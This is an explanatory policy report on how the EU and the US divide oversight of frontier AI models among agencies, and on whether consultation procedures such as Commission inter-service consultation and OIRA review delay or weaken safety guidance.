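# Divided Government Responsibility for Frontier AI: Whether Consultation Between Agencies Delays or Weakens Safety Guidance

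## What it means to divide AI oversight, and what consultation requires

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks, such as writing software, translating and answering questions about chemistry, and it classifies the most capable ones as having "systemic risk". Governments try to limit the harm these models could do partly through safety guidance, which here means any official text for developers or officials on how to assess or reduce AI risk, such as guidelines, codes of practice, testing frameworks and standards. In the European Union and the United States, ministries, directorates and agencies are each responsible for part of this guidance, and drafters must ask other bodies for their views before publishing many of the texts.

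The main question is whether consultation between agencies delays safety guidance, weakens it or leaves risks unattended. Some people think one lead authority, an agency that drafts the guidance and answers for it, should have the final word, because shared responsibility slows decisions and makes it harder to tell who is to blame. Others want several agencies to share the task, since each knows things the others do not and can catch their mistakes. Still others think the division of responsibility matters less than what political leaders want and whether the agencies have enough skilled staff.

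### Why one model falls under many bodies

A public body's competence is its legal power to act on a matter. Congress grants US federal agencies this power through "organic statutes", which also set the limits of each agency's jurisdiction, as the national-security law publication Lawfare explains. The statutes deal with subjects such as banking, exports or fraud. A frontier model can be useful and dangerous in all of these areas, so it falls under several agencies' jurisdictions, though no one planned the overlap.

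The response to Anthropic's Mythos models shows how quickly the number of government bodies involved in AI oversight can grow. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a model the company previewed in April 2026 could find complicated software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. The Treasury, which oversees the security of the financial sector, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

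Ten days later, Anthropic switched off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to keep all foreign nationals away from them. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish its legal basis. The most likely basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), is a 2018 law controlling exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

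This is odd because the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave Commerce almost nothing to do. Its standards institute was one of several offices that others had to consult. But Commerce's export powers come from a statute, and the order expressly leaves each department's statutory authority unchanged, so Commerce kept those powers despite its small role in the order.

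The discussion so far has mostly concerned cyber defence. For biological weapons, the Energy Department's nuclear-weapons laboratories would matter more because they have deep expertise in chemical and biological threats, and Horizon expects a shock in biology to bring in a different set of offices. Consumer protection belongs to the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman now co-leads the White House's AI task force with the director of national intelligence, according to an October report by Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*. A model that handles patients' records concerns data-protection authorities, and once a manufacturer builds it into a diagnostic device, it also concerns medical-product regulators. The United Kingdom more or less takes this approach. It relies on its existing sectoral regulators, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar,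 R S and colleagues, 2026).

None of this is unique to AI. The average US law delegates power to almost three agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, a study of how US agencies make policy together. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) begin with President Obama's joke that the Interior Department looks after salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. They distinguish overlapping powers, where two bodies have the same or similar functions, from fragmented powers, where each body handles part of a larger problem. Overlap tends to produce contradictory instructions, while fragmentation can leave part of the problem unaddressed. Both are hard to undo because congressional committees, agencies and interest groups become attached to the existing arrangement.

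### Three ways of dividing competence

Governments can divide competence by subject, by stage or by level of government.

The most familiar way to divide oversight is by subject. In the United States, the NSA judges what a model can do in cyber operations, while a bureau of the Commerce Department controls exports.

Oversight can be divided by the stages of a model's life. During research, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their technology and data centres. Before release, developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Once the model is in use, the Justice Department prosecutes people who use it to break into computers. The weak point is the handover between stages, because officials can't act on what testers learned before release unless they are told about it.

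Oversight is most clearly divided by level of government in the European Union, where the AI Office (the European Commission's unit for supervising general-purpose models), the rest of the Commission and national institutions share enforcement of the AI Act. The United States has a similar division. It has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that state law supplies many of the binding rules for particular uses.

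The three divisions overlap. The same model can concern the NSA before release, because of its cyber capabilities, and a state regulator a month later, because an employer uses it to screen job applicants.

### From notice to concurrence

When several bodies share authority, somebody has to settle what each owes the others. Consultation requires a body to ask another for its view, but not to follow it. Concurrence requires the other body to agree before the lead authority may issue the text. Freeman and Rossi found several requirements in US law that fall between the two. The weakest arrangement is notice alone, as when agencies list their planned rules in a shared public agenda. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies government procedure, advises agencies to watch that agenda for rules that relate to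 their own work.

| Obligation | What the lead authority must do | Who can stop the text | Example from US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Let others know that a text is coming | Only the lead authority | The shared agenda of planned rules |
| Optional consultation | Nothing, though it may ask | Only the lead authority | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies on a pesticide application |
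| Required consultation | Ask before acting | In law, only the lead authority | Agencies ask the wildlife services about projects that could harm protected species |
| Consultation with a public reply | Publish the other body's comments and its own answer | In law, only the lead authority, though a court may later examine the answer | The EPA answers the agriculture and health departments on pesticide regulations |
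| Presumption in favour of the advice | Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the lead authority's legal duties, and publish findings to justify any refusal | The lead authority, which now carries the burden of justifying a refusal | The federal energy regulator licenses hydropower dams |
| Concurrence | Obtain agreement | The lead authority or the body whose agreement it needs | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement to rules on coal-mining waste |

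Coordination has no fixed place in the table. The word suggests more than asking for another body's views. It means roughly that the bodies should end up with compatible positions, but it rarely comes with a rule for what happens when they do not. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate federal permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the agencies signed another agreement, this time with timelines and a single shared record. Freeman and Rossi observe that a disgruntled agency can block such an agreement by refusing to cooperate. Any agency whose help a coordinated text needs can therefore veto it in practice, even without the legal power to do so.

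Executive Order 14409 uses "in consultation with" and "in coordination with" in the same sentence without defining either. It also makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for the cyber tests and the voluntary access scheme. Freeman and Rossi class joint responsibility as a form of concurrence, because each partner can refuse to agree. But the NSA's director alone decides which models the order covers, and can overrule the people the order requires the director to consult.

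A duty merely to consult can also turn into a veto, sometimes because of the courts. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency is formally free to ignore the wildlife services' advice, but it risks penalties and defeat in court if it does. The Supreme Court said in 1997 that the advice has a "powerful coercive effect".

The other route is through a superior who expects agencies to agree. Most US agencies must send significant rules to a White House office, which circulates them to other agencies and has a process for handling conflicts. Suppose Commerce drafts guidance on testing models and another department dislikes one paragraph. Consultation alone would let Commerce publish anyway. But if the office that clears the draft wants the two departments to settle the matter first, the other department can hold up the guidance by continuing to object. Commerce can then wait or give up the paragraph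 in exchange for a publication date, and it has a reason to give up the paragraph because delay hurts Commerce but barely affects the other department.

A superior can remove this veto by ruling on the dispute quickly or by setting a time limit for objections. The pesticide law in the table sets such a limit by requiring the EPA to publish and answer the other departments' comments only if they arrive within thirty days. ACUS recommends a milder step, that an agency explain why when it rejects another agency's substantive comments, but this assumes the agency feels free to reject them.

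### How to recognise delay, dilution and a gap

It is easy to complain that consultation slows or weakens a text, and harder to check.

Guidance is delayed if its legal deadline has passed and the text does not exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists each task in the executive order with the bodies responsible and a due date. The clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities was due on 2 July 2026, and the cyber tests and the voluntary access scheme on 1 August. Outsiders cannot always check whether such deadlines were met. In mid-October the administration's framework for frontier models was still not public, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, so nobody outside could compare its terms with what the order required. Legislators can also move a deadline, as the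 European Union did in 2026 for several duties on high-risk AI systems. Those duties are not late by the new dates, so it is fairest to record both the original and the new ones. Even then, a missed deadline does not show that consultation caused the delay, because an office with too few staff can miss deadlines without consulting anyone.

Dilution is a change between drafts that reduces the scope, strictness, duration or publicity of a safety measure. Identifying it requires two versions of the same text. An earlier draft of the executive order, as SiliconANGLE relayed from Politico, asked developers to give the government access to covered models up to 90 days before release. In the signed order, the period is up to 30 days. This is dilution by duration, though the two figures may not be directly comparable because the 30 days are counted back from the day a developer plans to share the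 model with "other trusted partners", which can come well before a public release. A bigger problem is that earlier drafts are seldom available. US freedom-of-information law exempts many communications between agencies, so the evidence often depends on a leak, and a leaked draft shows what changed but not who asked for the change.

A gap is a risk that no body has both the duty and the means to address. One way to test for a gap is to name a specific risk and look for the body responsible for it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a good example, a cyberattack that spreads until it compromises a research laboratory's biosafety procedures. Mengesha criticizes AI companies for safety policies that treat each kind of hazard separately, but the same example can be used to test a government. In the United States, much of the cyber expertise is in the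 NSA and CISA, and a good deal of the biological expertise is in the Energy Department's laboratories, so responsibility for this risk falls to whichever body, if any, has the job of connecting them.

An agency with clear responsibility may still lack the resources or power to act on it. CISA has a clear duty to protect critical infrastructure, but the administration has cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Congressional Research Service warns that the access scheme, which is voluntary, could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

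### Why a softer text can be as safe

Diluting the text of guidance does not necessarily make people less safe. Voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law can, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, although a company that ignores it faces no penalty. A consulted agency may also improve and shorten a draft by removing a test that does not measure what the drafters thought it did.

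A longer access period also isn't necessarily safer. In a voluntary scheme, 30 days of access that every developer grants could yield more testing than 90 days that most of them refuse, but 30 days could also be too short to find anything important. Keeping test thresholds secret prevents independent researchers from checking them, but it also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the line. Anyone who claims that a change made a measure less safe has to estimate how developers would have behaved under the earlier draft, and comparing the wording isn't enough to do that.

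## How the European Union divides the work and clears a guideline

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and the AI systems that companies build on them. A model is the trained software that turns a prompt into an answer. A system is a finished product built on one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission supervises the models for the whole Union. The member states supervise most systems, but a July 2026 amendment gave the Commission sole charge of many systems whose maker also built the model.

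### Who does what under the AI Act

| Body | Role under the AI Act | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some systems, and drafts guidelines | 64, 75, 88 |
| European Artificial Intelligence Board (AI Board) | Brings together one representative from each member state to advise the Commission and help national authorities act consistently | 65, 66 |
| Scientific panel | Gives independent expert advice and warns the AI Office about dangerous models | 68, 69, 90 |
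| National market surveillance authorities | Supervise most AI systems | 70, 74 |
| Data protection authorities | Usually supervise high-risk systems for policing, border control and justice | 74(8) |
| Financial supervisors | Supervise high-risk systems directly connected with regulated financial services | 74(6) |
| Fundamental rights bodies, such as equality bodies | Obtain documents about AI systems that they need for their own work | 77 |

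The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, and is not a separate agency. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, according to the definitions in Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities*. The AI Office can draft a guideline, but only the Commission can issue it, after other departments have commented.

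The Board and the scientific panel advise, and neither can stop the Commission from publishing a guideline or fining a company. The panel can, however, prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. National authorities may also ask the panel for help through a channel that the AI Office provides.

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that each member state appoints one or more market surveillance authorities. Several states were late in doing so. These authorities check whether products on sale comply with EU law, and a state with several of them picks one as the contact point for everyone else. Data protection authorities have a second role that the table doesn't show. They enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, against any company that handles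 personal data, regardless of who supervises its AI system under the AI Act.

### The Commission's powers over models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has "exclusive powers" to enforce these duties and must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). A national authority may ask the Commission to act but can't enforce these duties itself.

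The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model after consulting the Board (Article 92) and ask its provider to fix, restrict or withdraw it (Article 93). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

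The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a Commission regulation that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission may demand a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It may also ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would let the provider watch what the evaluators are doing. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any model provider in the previous twelve months.

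A provider has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings against it. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided it has made a preliminary finding that the provider broke the rules.

These powers go further than the voluntary access scheme in Executive Order 14409, because a provider that refuses access risks a fine. But the AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the AI Office might not start its own evaluation until people are using the model.

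### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The original law was less clear about who supervised a system when the same company had built both the system and its model. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), the AI Office had "powers to monitor and supervise" such a system, and all the powers of a market surveillance authority. But that text did not remove the same powers from national authorities, so both could have investigated the same product.

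The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. It also widened the category to include systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group. The AI Office now also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act, even if an unrelated company built the model.

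The change came six days before Article 75 was due to apply, so the shared arrangement never operated. There is therefore no experience to show whether it would have duplicated investigations or caught more problems. The legislators gave "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" as their reasons for the change.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems even if one company built both the model and the system that uses it. These are AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices; AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice; and certain systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The legislators wanted to leave responsibility with national authorities particularly where a sector already had specialised supervision.

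For the systems that moved to its supervision, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices during an inspection. It can fine companies, accept binding promises from them and impose daily penalties until they comply. If a high-risk system needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment, but it must delegate the testing to specialised bodies.

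National authorities still have a role under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75*. They must help the AI Office with inspections on their territory. The AI Office must notify a national authority before banning a system from that country's market, and it consults the authorities on other matters "where appropriate", which leaves it a good deal of discretion. A national authority that suspects a company of breaking the rules can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

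Some of the division remains even inside the Commission. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, so information it holds about a platform's AI system under one law may help it enforce the other. According to the Omnibus's explanatory text, it can use the information that way only if the company agrees.

Whether the AI Office can handle the extra work depends partly on money. Article 64 now requires "adequate resources" for the office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the law doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff.

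### One company before and after the Omnibus

Suppose a company based in Ireland trains a general-purpose model and also sells a recruitment tool built on it. Employers in France and Germany use the tool to rank applicants. The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk under point 4 of Annex III, and none of the Omnibus's exceptions covers them.

| What needs supervision | Under the 2024 text | Under the Omnibus |
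|---|---|---|
| The model | The Commission, through the AI Office | No change |
| The company as the tool's provider | National market surveillance authorities, with the AI Office holding parallel powers | The AI Office alone |
| Serious incidents involving the tool | The company reports to the authority where the incident happened | The company reports to the AI Office, which informs the Irish authority |
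| French and German employers that use the tool | Their national market surveillance authorities | No change in practice |
| The company's use of the tool to hire its own staff | The Irish market surveillance authority, with the AI Office holding parallel powers | The AI Office alone |
| Applicants' personal data | Data protection authorities, with the Irish one usually leading on the company | No change |
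| Discrimination against applicants | Equality bodies and other fundamental rights bodies | The same bodies, which now request AI Act documents through the competent market surveillance authority |

The company doesn't have to deal with every body in the AI Act. The Board has no power over it, and the scientific panel would be involved only if it raised an alert about the model or the Commission appointed a panel member to evaluate the model. A financial supervisor wouldn't become responsible even if a bank bought the tool, because hiring isn't a financial service. The company also doesn't need an outside assessor, because providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance before sale.

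The Omnibus simplifies oversight for the company, which now answers to one authority under the AI Act for both its model and its tool, but a complaint from someone the tool has harmed can still involve several. If an applicant in Lyon complains that the tool marks down older people, the French market surveillance authority can check whether the employer used it properly. If the fault lies in the tool's design, the French authority has to ask the AI Office to investigate and may wait four months to hear whether it will. A French equality body could look into the same complaint under discrimination law. It would presumably have to request the company's AI Act documents from the AI Office, which now acts as the company's market surveillance authority, but it keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

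Ownership also matters more than before, so two tools with the same model and the same flaw could have different supervisors. If a rival company paid for access to the same model and built a nearly identical recruitment tool, national authorities would supervise that tool, because the rival didn't develop the model and isn't part of the developer's group. If those authorities couldn't get information about the model themselves, they could ask the AI Office, which would have up to 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant.

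Much of this division of responsibility concerns future enforcement, because the Omnibus postponed the main duties for recruitment tools from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Office has exclusive competence over the company's tool but can't enforce most of the rules for such tools.

### How a guideline gets through the Commission

The authorities in the example will all need to interpret the same rules, and Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines to help them. Among other subjects, the guidelines must cover Article 25, which sets out the duties that companies along the AI supply chain have to one another. For example, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the "necessary information" and technical access it will provide. The guidelines could explain what information is necessary.

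The Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), govern how a guideline gets from first draft to publication. They apply to guidelines as well as laws because an "act" includes any initiative within the Commission's remit.

The department in charge, here DG CONNECT, drafts the text and has to work with the other departments concerned from the outset (Article 54). For important or complex proposals, departments may work in a coordination group, which officials often call a steering group. Here the group might include the departments for justice, employment and industry. Departments can influence the text most easily at this stage, because none has yet taken a formal position.

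**Clearance to launch.** If the draft is politically sensitive or important, the commissioner responsible must agree to it before the formal consultation starts (Article 55). The Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's work for its president, must be consulted on such drafts, on texts in the Commission's annual work programme, and on texts that have gone through a public consultation (Article 56). The rules don't require the Secretariat-General to approve the launch of an ordinary consultation, but they allow the president to set further procedures, so such a check can exist in practice.

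**Inter-service consultation** is the Commission's formal procedure for gathering departments' opinions on a draft. DG CONNECT must consult every department with a "legitimate interest" in the text and give them at least ten working days to answer (Article 59). They can agree on more time in exceptional cases. If the matter is urgent, the Secretariat-General can approve a fast-track consultation, which normally gives departments at least 48 hours to read the documents (Article 60). A department isn't supposed to use the fast track to make up for its own delays, but the European Ombudsman has criticised the Commission for hurried consultations.

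The Legal Service, the Commission's own lawyers, sees almost every document. DG CONNECT must consult it on any text that may have legal implications, unless the Legal Service has agreed to exempt a recurring type of text (Article 57). It checks that the draft complies with EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights. For the Article 25 guidelines, it might object that a sentence creates a new duty for model suppliers, which a guideline can't do.

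**Replies and silence.** Officials commonly sort replies into agreement, agreement with comments and disagreement. The rules don't contain this list, but they mention opinions "with or without comments" and require "positive" opinions at later stages, which implies that an opinion can also be negative. A department that misses the deadline counts as having agreed, so it can't hold up a guideline simply by not replying.

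DG CONNECT then revises the draft in light of the comments and sends it back to the departments. If it rejects a comment, it must tell them why before the adoption procedure begins (Article 62). The US advisory body ACUS recommends a similar practice to American agencies, but Commission departments are required to do this.

**Disagreement.** Suppose the justice department wants the guidelines to say that "necessary information" includes the results of a supplier's bias tests, and DG CONNECT thinks this asks too much of suppliers. The written procedure, the Commission's usual way of adopting a text without a meeting, requires a positive opinion from the Legal Service and every other department consulted (Article 18). A negative opinion from the justice department would therefore prevent DG CONNECT from using that procedure, whereas under consultation in the sense used earlier, it could note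 the objection and carry on. At this stage inter-service consultation works like concurrence, except that silence counts as agreement.

The Secretary-General can mediate or arbitrate between the two departments under the president's authority (Article 50). If that fails, the dispute goes to the cabinets, the small teams of political advisers who work for each commissioner. A member of the president's cabinet can chair a special meeting on the matter, and the heads of all the cabinets meet every week under the Secretary-General. Once the cabinets agree on a point, departments can't normally reopen it (Article 10).

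The heads of cabinet can also agree to proceed despite the justice department's negative opinion. The president can then propose finishing the text through a special written procedure, which requires approval from the Legal Service but not from the other departments (Article 22). If the cabinets can't agree, the commissioners can settle the matter at their own meeting, by a majority vote (14 of 27) if necessary. They can proceed without a positive opinion from the Legal Service, though a court might later rule against the decision.

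So the justice department can block the easy route but not the guideline itself, if DG CONNECT's commissioner is willing to use political influence to get it through. Most guidelines are technical, and a commissioner may not want to raise a dispute over bias tests with colleagues who have a budget or a trade war to discuss. DG CONNECT may then give way, as Commerce might in the earlier example, and accept the sentence or settle for something vaguer. The safety text could end up stronger or weaker, depending on what each department wanted.

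The Omnibus added a requirement that the Commission "involve" the AI Board when it issues guidelines under Article 96. The amended article doesn't say when the Commission should do this, or what it must do if the Board disagrees. The wording is stronger for codes of practice. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses whether a code covers what the Act requires, but it still makes the decision.

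The Board may affect the timetable more than its advisory role suggests. Under Article 54 of the rules of procedure, Commission officials need the agreement of the Legal Service, the Secretariat-General and any other department concerned before they present a Commission position to national authorities, even in an informal paper. The Board consists of national representatives, so this rule seems to apply when the AI Office wants to show it a draft guideline. DG CONNECT may therefore need the other departments' agreement twice, once before it goes to the Board and again in the formal consultation, when the Board's comments may have changed the text.

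If everyone consulted has agreed, the commissioners receive the draft and normally have at least five working days to react. The Commission adopts the draft when that time runs out unless somebody intervenes (Articles 17 and 19). Any commissioner can suspend the procedure by sending a reasoned request, and it stays suspended until that commissioner withdraws the request or the president puts the draft on a meeting agenda. The Commission can also let one commissioner adopt routine administrative texts alone, but only after the departments consulted have given positive opinions.

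Translation can add another step. The Commission can approve a text in principle before all the required language versions exist and let a commissioner formally adopt it once they are ready. A guideline's content may therefore be final for some time before it is formally adopted.

The fixed periods are short compared with the time governments often take to write guidance. Departments have ten working days and commissioners have five, for a total of three weeks, plus the time DG CONNECT needs to revise the text. The rules set no time limit on drafting, steering group talks or disputes between cabinets. If consultation made a guideline months late, the delay probably arose in those stages. The Commission has missed deadlines for AI Act guidance.

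Outsiders can rarely tell which stage delayed a text, because little of the process is public. DG CONNECT explains to other departments why it rejected their comments, but no rule requires it to tell anyone outside the Commission. Commission meetings are confidential, and under the rules, releasing the Legal Service's opinions is presumed to harm interests that EU law protects. If the Commission holds a public consultation on a draft, outsiders can at least compare that draft with the final guideline.

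## How the United States divides the work and clears an order or rule

The United States has no equivalent to the AI Act, so the federal bodies that oversee frontier models rely on powers Congress gave them for other purposes. A president can direct how agencies use those powers, but an executive order has legal force only if it rests on the Constitution or on a power Congress delegated, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide written for Congress.

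As a result, most of the federal bodies that know frontier models well can only ask a developer to cooperate. An export-control bureau is the federal body that can most quickly force a developer to withdraw a model.

### Who can compel a developer and who can only ask

| Body | What it can do about a frontier model | Can it compel the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Require a licence before foreigners receive controlled technology | Yes, sometimes by private letter |
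| Commerce: National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including CAISSI | Write standards and test models before release | No |
| NSA | Run classified cyber tests and decide which models count as covered | No |
| CISA | Give orders to civilian federal agencies and warnings to everyone else | No |
| Treasury | Run the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and impose sanctions | Only through sanctions, which fit AI models poorly |
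| Energy | Lend its laboratories' knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | No, it tests commercial models by agreement |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigate and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, but it doesn't approve models before release |
| White House science adviser and National Cyber Director | Advise the president and bring departments together | No |

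Commerce appears twice because BIS and NIST do different jobs. NIST houses the department's testing centre, CAISI, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, shortly after President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" to mark what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "The Era of Super Intelligence". Anthropic and OpenAI have let the centre test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Many other leading developers have since joined them, and all take part voluntarily.

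CISA's "binding operational directives" apply only to civilian federal agencies, so CISA can order the Agriculture Department to patch its servers but can't order a developer to hold back a model. The FTC can demand documents from a developer and sue it for misleading customers, for example about how well it protects their data.

The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, appears in the table only through the NSA, which is part of it. It influences developers mainly as a customer. In February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

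The two White House advisers have no authority over companies, but they can bring a dispute to the president. Since October 2026 they have shared that role with a "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

### How Commerce can stop a model with a letter

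BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can extend the controls by publishing a rule. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately.

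BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security points out that earlier letters concerned specific customers, whereas this one covered every foreign national in the world.

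Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, confirming that Commerce was relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd basis for restricting all foreigners and doubts that the letter was lawful.

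The legal problem is that someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to technology does not count as a release, and the agency has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a rival model on enough of Fable 5's answers, a method known as distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

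These doubts made no difference in June. Anthropic pulled both models within hours because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. Fable 5 stayed offline to the public for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Another company had sued over the directive a week earlier, but court cases usually take much longer than 18 days.

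The Treasury would have found it harder to do the same. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

The episode may have changed how developers respond to requests from other parts of the government. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats the request and the Anthropic letter as parts of one licensing regime. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. OpenAI mentioned no threat, so outsiders can't be sure why it agreed. But a competitor had just lost its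 two best models for two weeks, which would have given any developer in OpenAI's position good reason to agree.

### Regulatory review by the White House budget office

If BIS stopped writing letters and instead published a general rule requiring a licence for foreign access to any covered frontier model, the draft would go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). President Clinton set up the current procedure in Executive Order 12866 in 1993. It is meant partly to prevent one agency's decisions from conflicting with another's policies or plans, according to a copy of the order published by HHS, the US health department.

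OIRA, rather than BIS, would decide whether the rule was "significant" and therefore needed review. A licence requirement for the country's most advanced AI models would almost certainly be significant. BIS would then send OIRA the text, explain why the country needs the rule, and assess its costs and benefits. If the economic effects were large enough, BIS would also have to quantify the costs and benefits where possible and explain why it preferred its plan to the alternatives.

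OIRA would circulate the draft to other departments for interagency review. The State Department might worry about allies losing access, while the Energy Department might want the rule to mention biological risks. According to the Center for Effective Government, OIRA has 90 days to finish and can extend that once by 30 days, and BIS can't publish the rule during the review. The order also lets the head of the agency ask for more time, so a review can last longer than 120 days if the agency would rather keep negotiating than force a decision.

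If OIRA can't settle a dispute between departments, section 7 of Executive Order 12866 sends it to the president, or to the vice president if the president asks. Politicians also have the final say in the European Commission's procedure, but the order has nothing like the Commission's rule that silence counts as agreement.

Legally, the agency still makes the rule. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel examined an earlier version of this system in *Proposed Executive Order Entitled “Federal Regulation”* and concluded that presidential oversight doesn't displace functions that Congress gave to particular agencies. But an agency that can't publish until OIRA finishes its review needs something very close to OIRA's concurrence.

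Until 2025, this review didn't apply to independent regulatory agencies, which Congress had designed to be less subject to presidential control (National Law Review). President Trump's Executive Order 14215 ended the exemption in February of that year. The order applies to at least 20 bodies (Insurance Journal, 2025), including the FTC, the FCC and the SEC (FEDweek). The Federal Reserve is exempt for monetary policy but not for bank supervision (Federal Register, 2025). OIRA sent out a 25-page memo on the new system that April (Insurance Journal, 2025).

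An FTC rule on AI products would therefore now take the same route as a Commerce rule on AI exports. This makes it easier for the White House to notice when two agencies give developers contradictory instructions. It also means the FTC can no longer issue a significant rule that the White House opposes. This limit does not apply to individual lawsuits, which OIRA does not review.

Executive Order 14215 also settles some legal disputes. Officials may not contradict the president's or the attorney general's interpretation of the law in rules or guidance without permission, according to RegReport's *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies* (2025). If the FTC and Commerce disagreed about whether a statute covers AI models, the attorney general could decide, but that wouldn't help with a disagreement over whether a safety test works.

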